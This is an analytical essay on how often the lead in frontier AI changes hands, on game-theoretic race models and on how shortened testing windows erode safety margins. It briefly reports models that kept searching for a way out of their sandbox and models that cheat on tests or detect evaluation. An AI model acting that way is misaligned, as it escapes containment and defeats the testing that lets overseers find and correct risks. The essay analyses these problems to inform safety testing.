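# Constant model turnover and safety margins in the frontier AI race

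## How often the lead in frontier AI changes hands

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best measured capability when it is released. Five American companies build nearly all of them: OpenAI (which makes GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), and xAI, recently called SpaceXAI (Grok). Several Chinese companies follow some months behind, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM).

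A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. After training and before release, the company's staff, sometimes with outside specialists, run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do. These matter for safety because a model with dangerous capabilities needs safeguards that a weaker model doesn't. For its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) that measure whether a model can make vulnerable software run an attacker's code. It added two new benchmarks, because a model may score too well on old vulnerabilities if its training data included them, and it brought in internal and third-party experts. The developer then adjusts its safeguards, writes up the results and releases the model to everyone or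 to selected customers. The time evaluators have with a model before its release or internal use is called the testing window.

Here, the leading model is the one with the top score on a stated measure. The lead has changed hands often since early 2024, and people draw opposite lessons from that. Some argue that because nobody can keep a lead, developers can never rest, so they keep releasing models and cut the time for testing. Others argue that a transient lead, one that rivals will probably erase and its holder can later win back, is worth little, so a developer gives up little by pausing for safety work. A pause here means a temporary stop to training, internal use or release. Which argument is right depends partly on what is turning over and how fast.

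### Seventeen leading models

The best record of lead changes comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median lead among those 17 was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

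The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* brought Epoch AI's finding to a wider audience, reporting that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". That wording suggests that one company overtook another 17 times, but the count includes models replaced by others from the same company. Epoch AI measures the days between the release of one leading model and the release of the next, whoever made them. In its table of the longest leads, o1-mini led for 96 days before it was replaced by o1, also from OpenAI, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 after 61 days.

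Model tenure is how long one model holds the top score. Developer tenure is how long one developer holds it, counting its successive models together. The table below gives developer tenure, calculated from the release dates in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The calculation has Gemini 2.5 Pro taking the lead on 25 March 2025, the date implied by o1's 98-day tenure, instead of 31 March, the date in the September data.

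| Developer | Models that held the top score | From | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 Apr 2024 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 Sep 2024 | 194 days (28 weeks) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 days (31 weeks) |
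| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 180 days (26 weeks) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 84 days by 1 September, unfinished |

The lead passed from one company to another nine times. In the other eight changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held the top score for about four fifths of the time.

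Some of these changes rest on very small margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by about a third of a point, with an error band several points wide on each. The change in the last row is no more certain. When Epoch AI first published its count, GPT-5.5 Pro was still the leader, with Claude Fable 5 trailing by 0.3 points; after a refit of the index, Fable 5 led by 0.8 points. Both versions give 17 leaders, though the two lists must differ. Epoch treats any increase as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Seven weeks is therefore probably a low estimate of how long a model leads, and nine may be a high count of changes between developers.

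### Which tenure matters for which argument

Model tenure, the time a single model holds the lead, matters to evaluators because each new leader needs its own tests, whoever built it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Codex with GPT-5.4 Pro after 28 days, it created as much work for them as a rival's release would have. Anyone worried about shrinking testing windows can fairly cite the seven-week figure for model tenure.

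A company that pauses risks its own place at the top, so what it gives up depends on developer tenure. How quickly companies regain the lead varies widely. OpenAI lost it four times between February 2024 and November 2025 and regained it after 40, 84, 22 and 23 days. Anthropic lost it in September 2024 and took almost 21 months to regain it. Google lost it in December 2025 and had not regained it by the following September, and neither Meta nor xAI has ever held it on this index. A lead "can be regained", but so far only OpenAI has done so reliably within weeks.

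OpenAI's eight replacements of its own leading model are only partial evidence that a leader has to keep releasing models to stay ahead. In the September data from Epoch AI, o3 took the lead in April 2025 with a score of 147.1, which no rival model passed until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November. OpenAI released three models in between that raised its top score but added nothing to its time in the lead, since it would have lost the lead on the same day with o3 alone. Later releases did help in the stretch that began in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro alone would have kept OpenAI ahead for about 18 weeks, until Claude Opus 4.7 in mid-April, and its successors added roughly eight more weeks.

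This analysis relies on hindsight. OpenAI could not know in the summer of 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall 0.1 points short of o3, and a margin that small could as easily have gone the other way. Rivals might also have released different models if OpenAI had released fewer. Still, a company can feel pressure to keep releasing models even when the next rival is months away, and a count of releases can't distinguish that situation from one in which a rival is close behind.

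### What the index leaves out

Which developer leads also depends on the measure, so two developers can each believe they are ahead and have a published ranking to support it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models independently. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index with a score of 65. Yet IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the week of 16 to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon held first place and Fable 5.2 entered in seventh on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote. IT之家 rightly cautions that Arena records what users prefer and is not an absolute test of ability.

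A larger gap is that the index covers only models outsiders can test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its partners were already using the model to find and fix software bugs before any public release. The index has no score for it. During those weeks the official leader was an OpenAI model, but nobody outside the two companies could say whether OpenAI was really ahead. The tenures above do not reflect this deployment lag, the delay between a developer having a model internally and outsiders being able to observe it.

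### The followers, and the number of releases

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind those of the companies that trade the lead. They matter to both arguments because they limit how long only a few companies have a capability. Epoch AI estimated the lag for January to May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

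Four months is a lenient estimate of the lag, which grows to six months if the open model's score must exceed the older closed model's. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. The index may also overstate how well open models perform, because they tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and it may understate the closed frontier, because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where a lag matters most for safety. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index, where GLM-5.2 was level in June with GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months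 older. Overall, the lag seems to be between three and seven months, depending on the skill and the test, and even the low end is about twice the median model tenure.

Models are released much more often than the lead changes hands. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and puts the main US developers at 10 to 12 or more that month, including variants and updates. Together, that is nearly one a day. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts only major proprietary models from four US companies and finds 44 in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Releases also cluster. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's new flagship to 9 November, Google's to 10 November and OpenAI's to 17 November.

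Few of these releases compete for the lead, and many are smaller or cheaper versions of a flagship. Claude Fable 5 took the top score in June, and none of the twenty or so later models that Epoch AI lists up to mid-August scored higher. The release count is a reasonable guide to how much evaluators have to test, but it greatly overstates how often the lead changes hands.

### Why no lead has locked in

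Both arguments assume that the lead can keep changing hands. Lock-in is the point at which a lead becomes lasting because being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. The two usual explanations for how this could happen are revenue and AI research. The best model earns the money that buys computing power for the next one, or it speeds up the work on its successor. If either effect became strong enough, rivals would no longer be able to erase a lead of a few weeks, and a company that paused at the wrong moment could lose the race.

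The record shows no sign of lock-in, which should produce longer and longer stretches at the top for one developer and a growing gap to the next. The longest lead, GPT-4's, ended after a year. OpenAI's three long stretches since then lasted 194, 216 and 180 days, with no trend, and each ended when a rival took the lead. On 1 September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of the acceleration that strong feedback from AI into AI research should produce, though steady progress is little evidence of which developers are driving it.

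The lead has probably kept changing hands because the advantages of leading, though real, have been small compared with rivals' resources. Several companies have the money, chips and staff to train frontier models, and each published result shows the others what is possible. These conditions may not last. Because companies deploy models some time after developing them, a lead that had begun to compound would be visible inside a company before it appeared in any ranking. The lag between the best models and open-weight models has grown from three months to four, as it would if leaders were becoming harder to catch, though Epoch AI describes the new gap as slightly larger.

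## Races without a finish line, and why they are called Red Queen races

So far, developers that overtake their rivals in frontier AI have led for only weeks or months, and the contest has gone on. A Red Queen race is a contest with no end in which each side must keep improving just to hold its relative position. The research behind the name supports a weaker claim than the one often made by people who worry about shrinking safety tests, who take the idea to mean that everyone must always go as fast as possible. Some of the research suggests the opposite.

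### From fossils to Illinois banks

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the line in his 1973 paper *A New Evolutionary Law* to explain a pattern in the fossil record. For many groups of organisms, he plotted how many genera or families survived to each age. On a logarithmic scale the points fell roughly on straight lines, which means that an old genus was about as likely to die out in the next million years as a young one. He proposed that a species' surroundings keep getting worse because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too. Goodman and Ewald say he focused on how this mutual antagonism could make extinction rates regular.

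One can run a crude version of Van Valen's test on the lead in frontier AI. The eight completed stretches in which one developer led Epoch AI's index had a mean length of 104 days and a median of 78. If the risk of losing the lead were the same every day, the expected median would be about 72 days. The observed median is close to that, but eight stretches are too few to rule out much. The three longest all belong to OpenAI, so the risk may well differ between companies.

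Biologists still dispute Van Valen's law. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *red queen hypothesis*, extinction rates in real groups often depart from his curves, and critics point to lineages that barely changed in form for long periods. The entry also warns against treating the metaphor as an explanation, and that warning applies to AI as well.

William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the idea to companies in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996). In their theory, a company searches for improvements when its results fall below what it considers acceptable. The improvements make it a stronger competitor, which hurts its rivals' results, so they start searching too. Barnett and Hansen tested this on Illinois banks over most of the twentieth century by comparing each bank's risk of failure with the competition it had lived through. Banks with recent experience of competition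 were less likely to fail, while banks whose experience lay further in the past were more likely to fail, plausibly because they had learned lessons that no longer applied. Having to adapt to many different generations of rivals also raised a bank's risk of failure.

Competing therefore helped the banks somewhat, as long as what they had learned was still current. But Barnett and Hansen measured survival, which is weak evidence about whether a bank cut corners.

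The name is also misleading in an important way, because Alice stays in the same place, while AI developers keep their relative positions as their models become more capable. A model's dangers depend on what it can do, regardless of who is ahead, so the race can quickly expose everyone else to new dangers even if no company gains on its rivals.

### Races that end

Economists first studied races with a finish line, typically a patent. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) modelled two players competing for an indivisible prize. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. When competition does change the winner's behaviour, it does so only in the first stage of the race.

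A follower with no prospect of overtaking has little reason to continue. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* concludes that a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee staying ahead until the end. Even a follower whose chances are nearly as good as the leader's won't compete unless it can jump ahead. By this logic, the fact that several companies are still at the frontier is mild evidence that all those behind think they can still take the lead. Even Meta and xAI, which have never led, are still building models, though they may be competing for something other than first place.

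The best-known model of an AI race also has a finish line. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety is a handicap. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to the winner.

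Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower gives way as long as s is no higher than d/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if d/e is above 1. At the maximum enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader who is ahead by 0.05 runs a 95% risk.

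Close races are therefore the dangerous ones in this model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that more teams and more enmity can raise the risk, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Public benchmarks provide this kind of information.

Frontier developers do much more safety work than the race model implies. Taken literally, it implies that they would do almost none, since the best AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI have been almost level. One likely reason for the difference is that the race model allows only one race, with one winner. A team that loses has nothing left to compete for, so it will give up almost any amount of safety to avoid losing. A developer that expects another chance in two months has much less reason to risk everything on one release.

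### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of variable length, which takes W steps to finish. Each step brings a modest benefit b, which players share if they finish it together, and the first to complete the last step wins a much larger prize B. Safe players incur a cost c at each step and move at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid the cost and move at a higher speed s, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of a setback is p for a player who is always unsafe and proportionally lower for one who is unsafe some of the time. An unsafe player may also be caught, and then earns nothing in that round.

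Each player in the model always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Players tend to imitate strategies that earn more, and Han and colleagues calculate which strategies become common.

In a short race, the final prize divided over the W steps is much larger than the benefit of any single step. If everyone is unsafe, everyone finishes s times sooner but loses the winnings with probability p. The players as a group therefore do better if everyone is safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

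An individual player faces a different comparison. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half and nothing, respectively. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, an unsafe player wins three times as much on average, even before counting the gain in speed, so safety spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the players would be better off safe but unsafe play takes over.

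In a long race, the final prize is so far away that the benefit of each step matters more. In the paper's example with a setback risk of 60%, which falls well inside the dilemma zone when the race is short, the safe and conditional strategies take over once the race is long enough. With a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1, two safe players earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, but the setback risk reduces the expected value to 0.8. An unsafe player can exploit a conditional one for only a single round, which makes little difference in a long race.

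A contest over transient leads looks more like the long race, because each lead brings some revenue and attention and nobody expects the next one to decide the race. In this model, safe behaviour is easier to sustain when there is no finish line, which counts against the argument that an endless race must erode safety.

This result should be applied cautiously, because it depends on the setback hurting the player who took the risk. When the setback risk is low, Han and colleagues conclude that long races call for encouraging risk-taking, because it raises the players' average earnings. That calculation leaves out bystanders. They get similar results when setbacks can spread among the racers, but most people who might suffer from an AI accident aren't in the race. The model also fixes the total setback risk for the whole race, regardless of the number of steps. If each new frontier model adds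 risk, a longer race is more dangerous. Developers may also not believe they are in a long race. A company that expects AI research to make the next lead permanent has the incentives of a short race, whatever happened in the past two years.

### Close rivals do not always run hardest

In both of these AI models, the incentives stay the same throughout the race. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004), they change with a firm's position. Two firms innovate repeatedly, with no last round, and the gap between them is the difference in how many innovations each has introduced. Each firm chooses how much effort to make, and more effort makes its next innovation more likely but not certain. Hörner looks for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current gap, not on how it arose.

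Hörner finds that the two firms generally do not try hardest when they are level. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead that another success could put the rival out of reach and secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop the rival from getting away. A firm that is only slightly ahead has less to gain from a further push than a firm in either of these positions. The prospect of lock-in explains much of this pattern. Even in a race without a finish line, the hope of making the race uncompetitive can lead a firm that is ahead to keep investing.

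Real people seem to invest most when their rivals are close, as common intuition suggests. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, found this when they had subjects play endless research races in a laboratory. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition lasts or one side becomes entrenched, but the subjects' strategies were far less sensitive to them. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a similar pattern in races towards a target, where tied players made the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, varied the intensity of competition by changing how much firms earned when they were level with each other. More intense competition raised research spending by firms that were neck and neck and lowered it among those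 lagging behind, particularly when the time horizon was short.

The assumption that close rivals run hardest is therefore a reasonable guess about behaviour, but it doesn't follow from the logic of an endless race. The experiments are hard to apply to AI, because in most of Breitmoser and colleagues' treatments the races drifted towards entrenched leadership, whereas the lead in frontier AI has kept changing hands. Perhaps the advantages of leading are weaker in AI than in the experiments, or perhaps two years is too short to see the drift. All of these studies also measure effort, which threatens safety only if it takes time or staff away from testing.

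### Whether frontier AI fits the description

A race is a Red Queen race only if rewards depend on relative position, improvements lose their value as rivals catch up, and competitors who leave lose heavily. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much more fully than others.

The frontier AI race clearly meets the condition that improvements lose their value. A leading model soon loses the top score, and within months anyone can download one of similar ability. The old model still works as well as it did at release, but its developer can no longer charge for something nobody else has, and only a new model restores that advantage.

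Whether rewards depend on relative position is harder to establish. A customer choosing between two similar models will probably take the better one, and investors and job candidates notice who is ahead. But a model that fixes a bug is useful even if a rival's model would have fixed it faster. Developers also release many smaller and cheaper models that don't compete for the lead, which would make little sense if first place earned most of the money. Rank probably matters most where customers need the hardest tasks done and can switch easily, and much less elsewhere.

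In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) accepts that AI developers move fast and say they are racing, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for them, "even selfishly". If she is right, the developers' behaviour is poor evidence about their real incentives, because they could all be running towards something that none of them should want to reach first. The Red Queen idea assumes that keeping up is worthwhile, so it can't be used to judge whether it is.

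Abandoning frontier development for good would be very expensive for a company that has hired the researchers and bought or rented the chips, since many of them would be worth less in any other use. Falling behind for a while has been less serious. A species that falls behind may go extinct, and a bank may fail, but a frontier developer that falls behind has so far mostly lost only its position. OpenAI and Anthropic have both lost the top score and won it back.

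Frontier AI resembles a Red Queen race in its turnover, but much less so in the penalty for slowing down. Developers may still see that penalty as severe, especially if they expect the next lead to last.

### What people did in a simulated AI race

Formal models don't show how actual people respond to being overtaken. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this by turning a version of Han and colleagues' model into an online game. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them at random. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. After each round, both players could see what the other had chosen and how far each company had moved in total.

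A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe play also paid better in every round, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all of its earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser ran no such risk, and a setback did not affect the other player.

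The table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoff formulas.

| Maximum setback risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a 10% risk, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, and two players who both stay Safe earn far more than two who both choose Unsafe. A sensible player should therefore care a lot about the risk level and, at the two higher levels, about what the rival intends to do.

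In predictions registered before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han expected that people would play Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Both main predictions failed. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble made no significant difference. At 90% risk, people were therefore often choosing an option that would cost them most of their expected earnings if they and their rival kept choosing it. The researchers added a 10% risk group after seeing the early results. Unsafe play was more common there, at 64%, although one of the paper's captions reverses the direction of this difference.

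The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers devised after their predictions had failed, so these results are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that participants copied their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival had just done so. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the increase shrinks to about a third and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Copying of some kind remains the best explanation, because the pairs were random and it is unlikely that similar players simply happened to meet. Participants who chose Unsafe first also tended to choose it more often later, though this link weakened in the most detailed regression.

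The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, each step of advantage lowers the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter, so falling behind raises them. But the result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in an otherwise identical regression that omits the first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play the further ahead they are. Position and past choices are hard to separate in this game, partly because Unsafe moves are faster and so put the people who make them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

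The game also differs from a Red Queen race because it ends, though at an uncertain time. The prize for being ahead when it ends is worth far more than everything a player can earn along the way. In Han and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a short race than a long one. Players who fell behind had a reason to panic that a developer may not have in a race with many short-lived leads.

Even if both exploratory effects are real, faster turnover changes who is behind but not how many are behind, because there is only one leader at a time. So the fact that every leader soon falls behind does not show that rapid turnover makes everyone less safe. In a two-player game the effects roughly cancel, because one player is ahead by exactly as much as the other is behind.

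Copying is a better reason for the worry. If each developer cuts corners when it is behind and its rivals then do the same, turnover puts every developer in a position to start the corner-cutting, including one that would have been careful had it stayed ahead. Developers also know much less about their rivals' choices than the participants did. A developer can see that a rival has released a new model, but usually not how much testing the rival skipped, if any. It may therefore cut its own testing to match a speed that the rival achieved with better engineering or more chips. Copying could also help, because participants were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe. For AI developers to do the same, they would have to be able to see each other being careful.

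## What a safety margin is and how frequent releases can use it up

The usual worry about a fast AI race is that it reduces safety margins. A model's safety margin is the amount by which its testing and safeguards exceed what its risks require, and it is negative when they fall short. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model's risks require. People therefore judge it by things that are easier to measure, such as the number of days testers had, and an argument that works for one of these measures can fail for another.

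### Time, coverage and headroom

The testing window is the easiest to observe because it is a length of time. Coverage is the share of the needed testing that evaluators actually complete. Headroom is how far a model's capabilities fall short of what its safeguards can handle. Suppose a company's filters reliably stop amateurs from getting help with a cyberattack but don't stop skilled attackers. Those filters are good enough while the model can't usefully help skilled attackers. Once it can, the headroom is negative, even if the company tests for as long and its filters work as well as before.

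One of these can grow while another shrinks. Suppose evaluators had ten days with the last model and completed 200 test runs a day, or 2,000 in all. They get 15 days with its successor, but it takes three times as long on each task, so they complete only 1,000 runs.

Anthropic made this kind of trade-off in October 2024. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for testing and safeguarding its models, had required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) records that one round finished three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their methods. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This probably made each round of testing better, but it also let models improve for twice as long between rounds, which could use up the safety margin unnoticed.

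A safety margin can also disappear when the testing schedule hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran. The new model often kept looking for a way out, so a sandbox that had been adequate for earlier models no longer was. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behavior.

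### What extra days of testing buy

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 run in 1,000, and testers manage 200 runs a day. The chance that n runs all miss the behaviour is 0.999 to the power n. That chance is 37% after five days (1,000 runs) and 5% after 15 days (3,000 runs). A company that cuts testing from 15 days to five is therefore about seven times as likely to miss the behaviour.

The effect depends heavily on how rare the behaviour is.

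| How often the behaviour appears | Chance of seeing it in 5 days | Chance of seeing it in 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 1% | 3% |

The extra ten days matter most for behaviours that are neither common nor very rare, because testers find common ones in either window and will probably miss very rare ones in both. Even in the longer window, if 3,000 runs turn up no harmful responses, testers can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A product that handles a million requests a day could still produce hundreds of harmful responses in that time.

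Some risks are much rarer than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries that produce harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples. At 200 runs a day, testers would need about 150 days for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour, and no frontier developer is likely to wait that long. The paper instead combines steering, which pushes a model towards a chosen kind of output, with statistical methods for estimating rare events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad output. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast behaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Methods like these can raise test coverage even as the testing window shrinks.

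The worked example is also optimistic. It assumes that the runs are independent, but if the day's 200 runs are ten rewordings of each of 20 tasks, and the behaviour appears only on certain tasks, the useful sample may be closer to 20 than to 200. Rewording still has some value, since the tail-risk study found that even small changes to the input affect the outputs. The example also assumes that testers recognise the behaviour when they see it, and it leaves out the time needed to respond. If they first see the behaviour on day 14, they have one day left to find the cause, fix it and test again.

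The most doubtful assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them. If the model recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, the rate that testers see falls to 1 in 5,000, and 15 days of testing give them only a 45% chance of catching the behaviour. If it recognises every test, extra days of the same testing won't reveal the behaviour.

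### Why a race might squeeze testing

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the most careful version of the argument that competition shortens testing. All three were at OpenAI when they wrote it. The compression argument, as applied to a race with frequent releases, has four premises:

1. Developers are continually rewarded for being at or near the front.
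2. Delaying a release costs a developer some of its position.
3. A developer can cut testing without an immediate, visible penalty.
4. Its rivals will do the same.

If all four hold, each developer cuts testing to gain ground, but because the others do the same, they end up in roughly the order they would have been in anyway, with riskier models. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth it for the winner. Their analysis also covers races with no finish line, as long as moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, several companies are close together and none of them has an entrenched lead.

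Askell and colleagues qualify the premise about rewards more than any other. A company that moves second can learn from the leader's research, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction that AI will follow them. Rank in frontier AI probably matters much more to some customers than to others, so the pressure is real but uneven.

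Whether a delay changes a developer's rank depends on how close the race is. Epoch AI's capability index has advanced by about 14 points a year, so ten extra days of testing correspond to about 0.4 points. The top two developers were less than a point apart in September 2026, so ten days could easily decide who holds first place. But 0.4 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. A short delay can lose a company first place even when hardly any customer could tell the difference.

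Testing also doesn't have to delay a release, because a company can test early versions during training, or test one model while it trains the next. Askell and colleagues need only assume that money spent on safety speeds a company up less than money spent elsewhere, which is easy to accept. If it holds, a company has a reason to underfund testing even when testing wouldn't delay a release.

### Who pays for skipped tests

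It is partly true that companies can cut testing without being noticed. Customers can see a model's price and try out its abilities, but they can't see how many test runs its developer skipped. A developer that tests for five days instead of 15 will also usually face no consequences. In the worked example, it still has a 63% chance of finding the behaviour, and many models won't have such a behaviour at all.

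But when testers miss a common failure, the public may find it quickly. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 requests and handles a million requests a day will misbehave about 1,000 times on its first day. How soon a penalty comes depends on whether the failure hurts the person who sees it. Users whose files the model deletes will complain within hours, but someone who wanted instructions for an attack has no reason to report receiving them.

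In ordinary markets, Askell and colleagues explain, buyers avoid products they believe to be unsafe, courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators add rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to be careful. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Many people at AI companies also care about the harm their products might do, regardless of what it would cost the business.

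These pressures have gaps, which matter most for the harms that frontier evaluations are meant to detect. Buyers can't punish carelessness they don't know about, and a company that is overconfident about its own model won't see a reason to test it further. Many victims of an AI failure may never have bought the product. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion that does $10 trillion of damage to others loses at most a tenth of that amount. Courts may also be too slow for a fast-moving technology.

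Reputation and liability therefore probably do a lot to prevent frequent failures that hurt paying customers and are easy to trace, but they do much less to prevent a rare catastrophe that harms strangers. A company can respond sensibly to every market signal and still invest too little in testing for the worst risks.

A developer can act on what it expects its rivals to do, even if it hasn't seen them cut corners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is an example. Anthropic once promised to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one careful developer paused alone. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, so it changed its policy because of what it expected its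 rivals to do, although a company could also use its rivals as an excuse for a change it wanted anyway.

None of this shows how much competition has reduced testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, but rivalry is only one possible reason. The argument that competition shortens testing is most convincing where outsiders can't see the testing but would bear the harm, and least convincing where a developer loses little by releasing second.

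### The case for small, frequent releases

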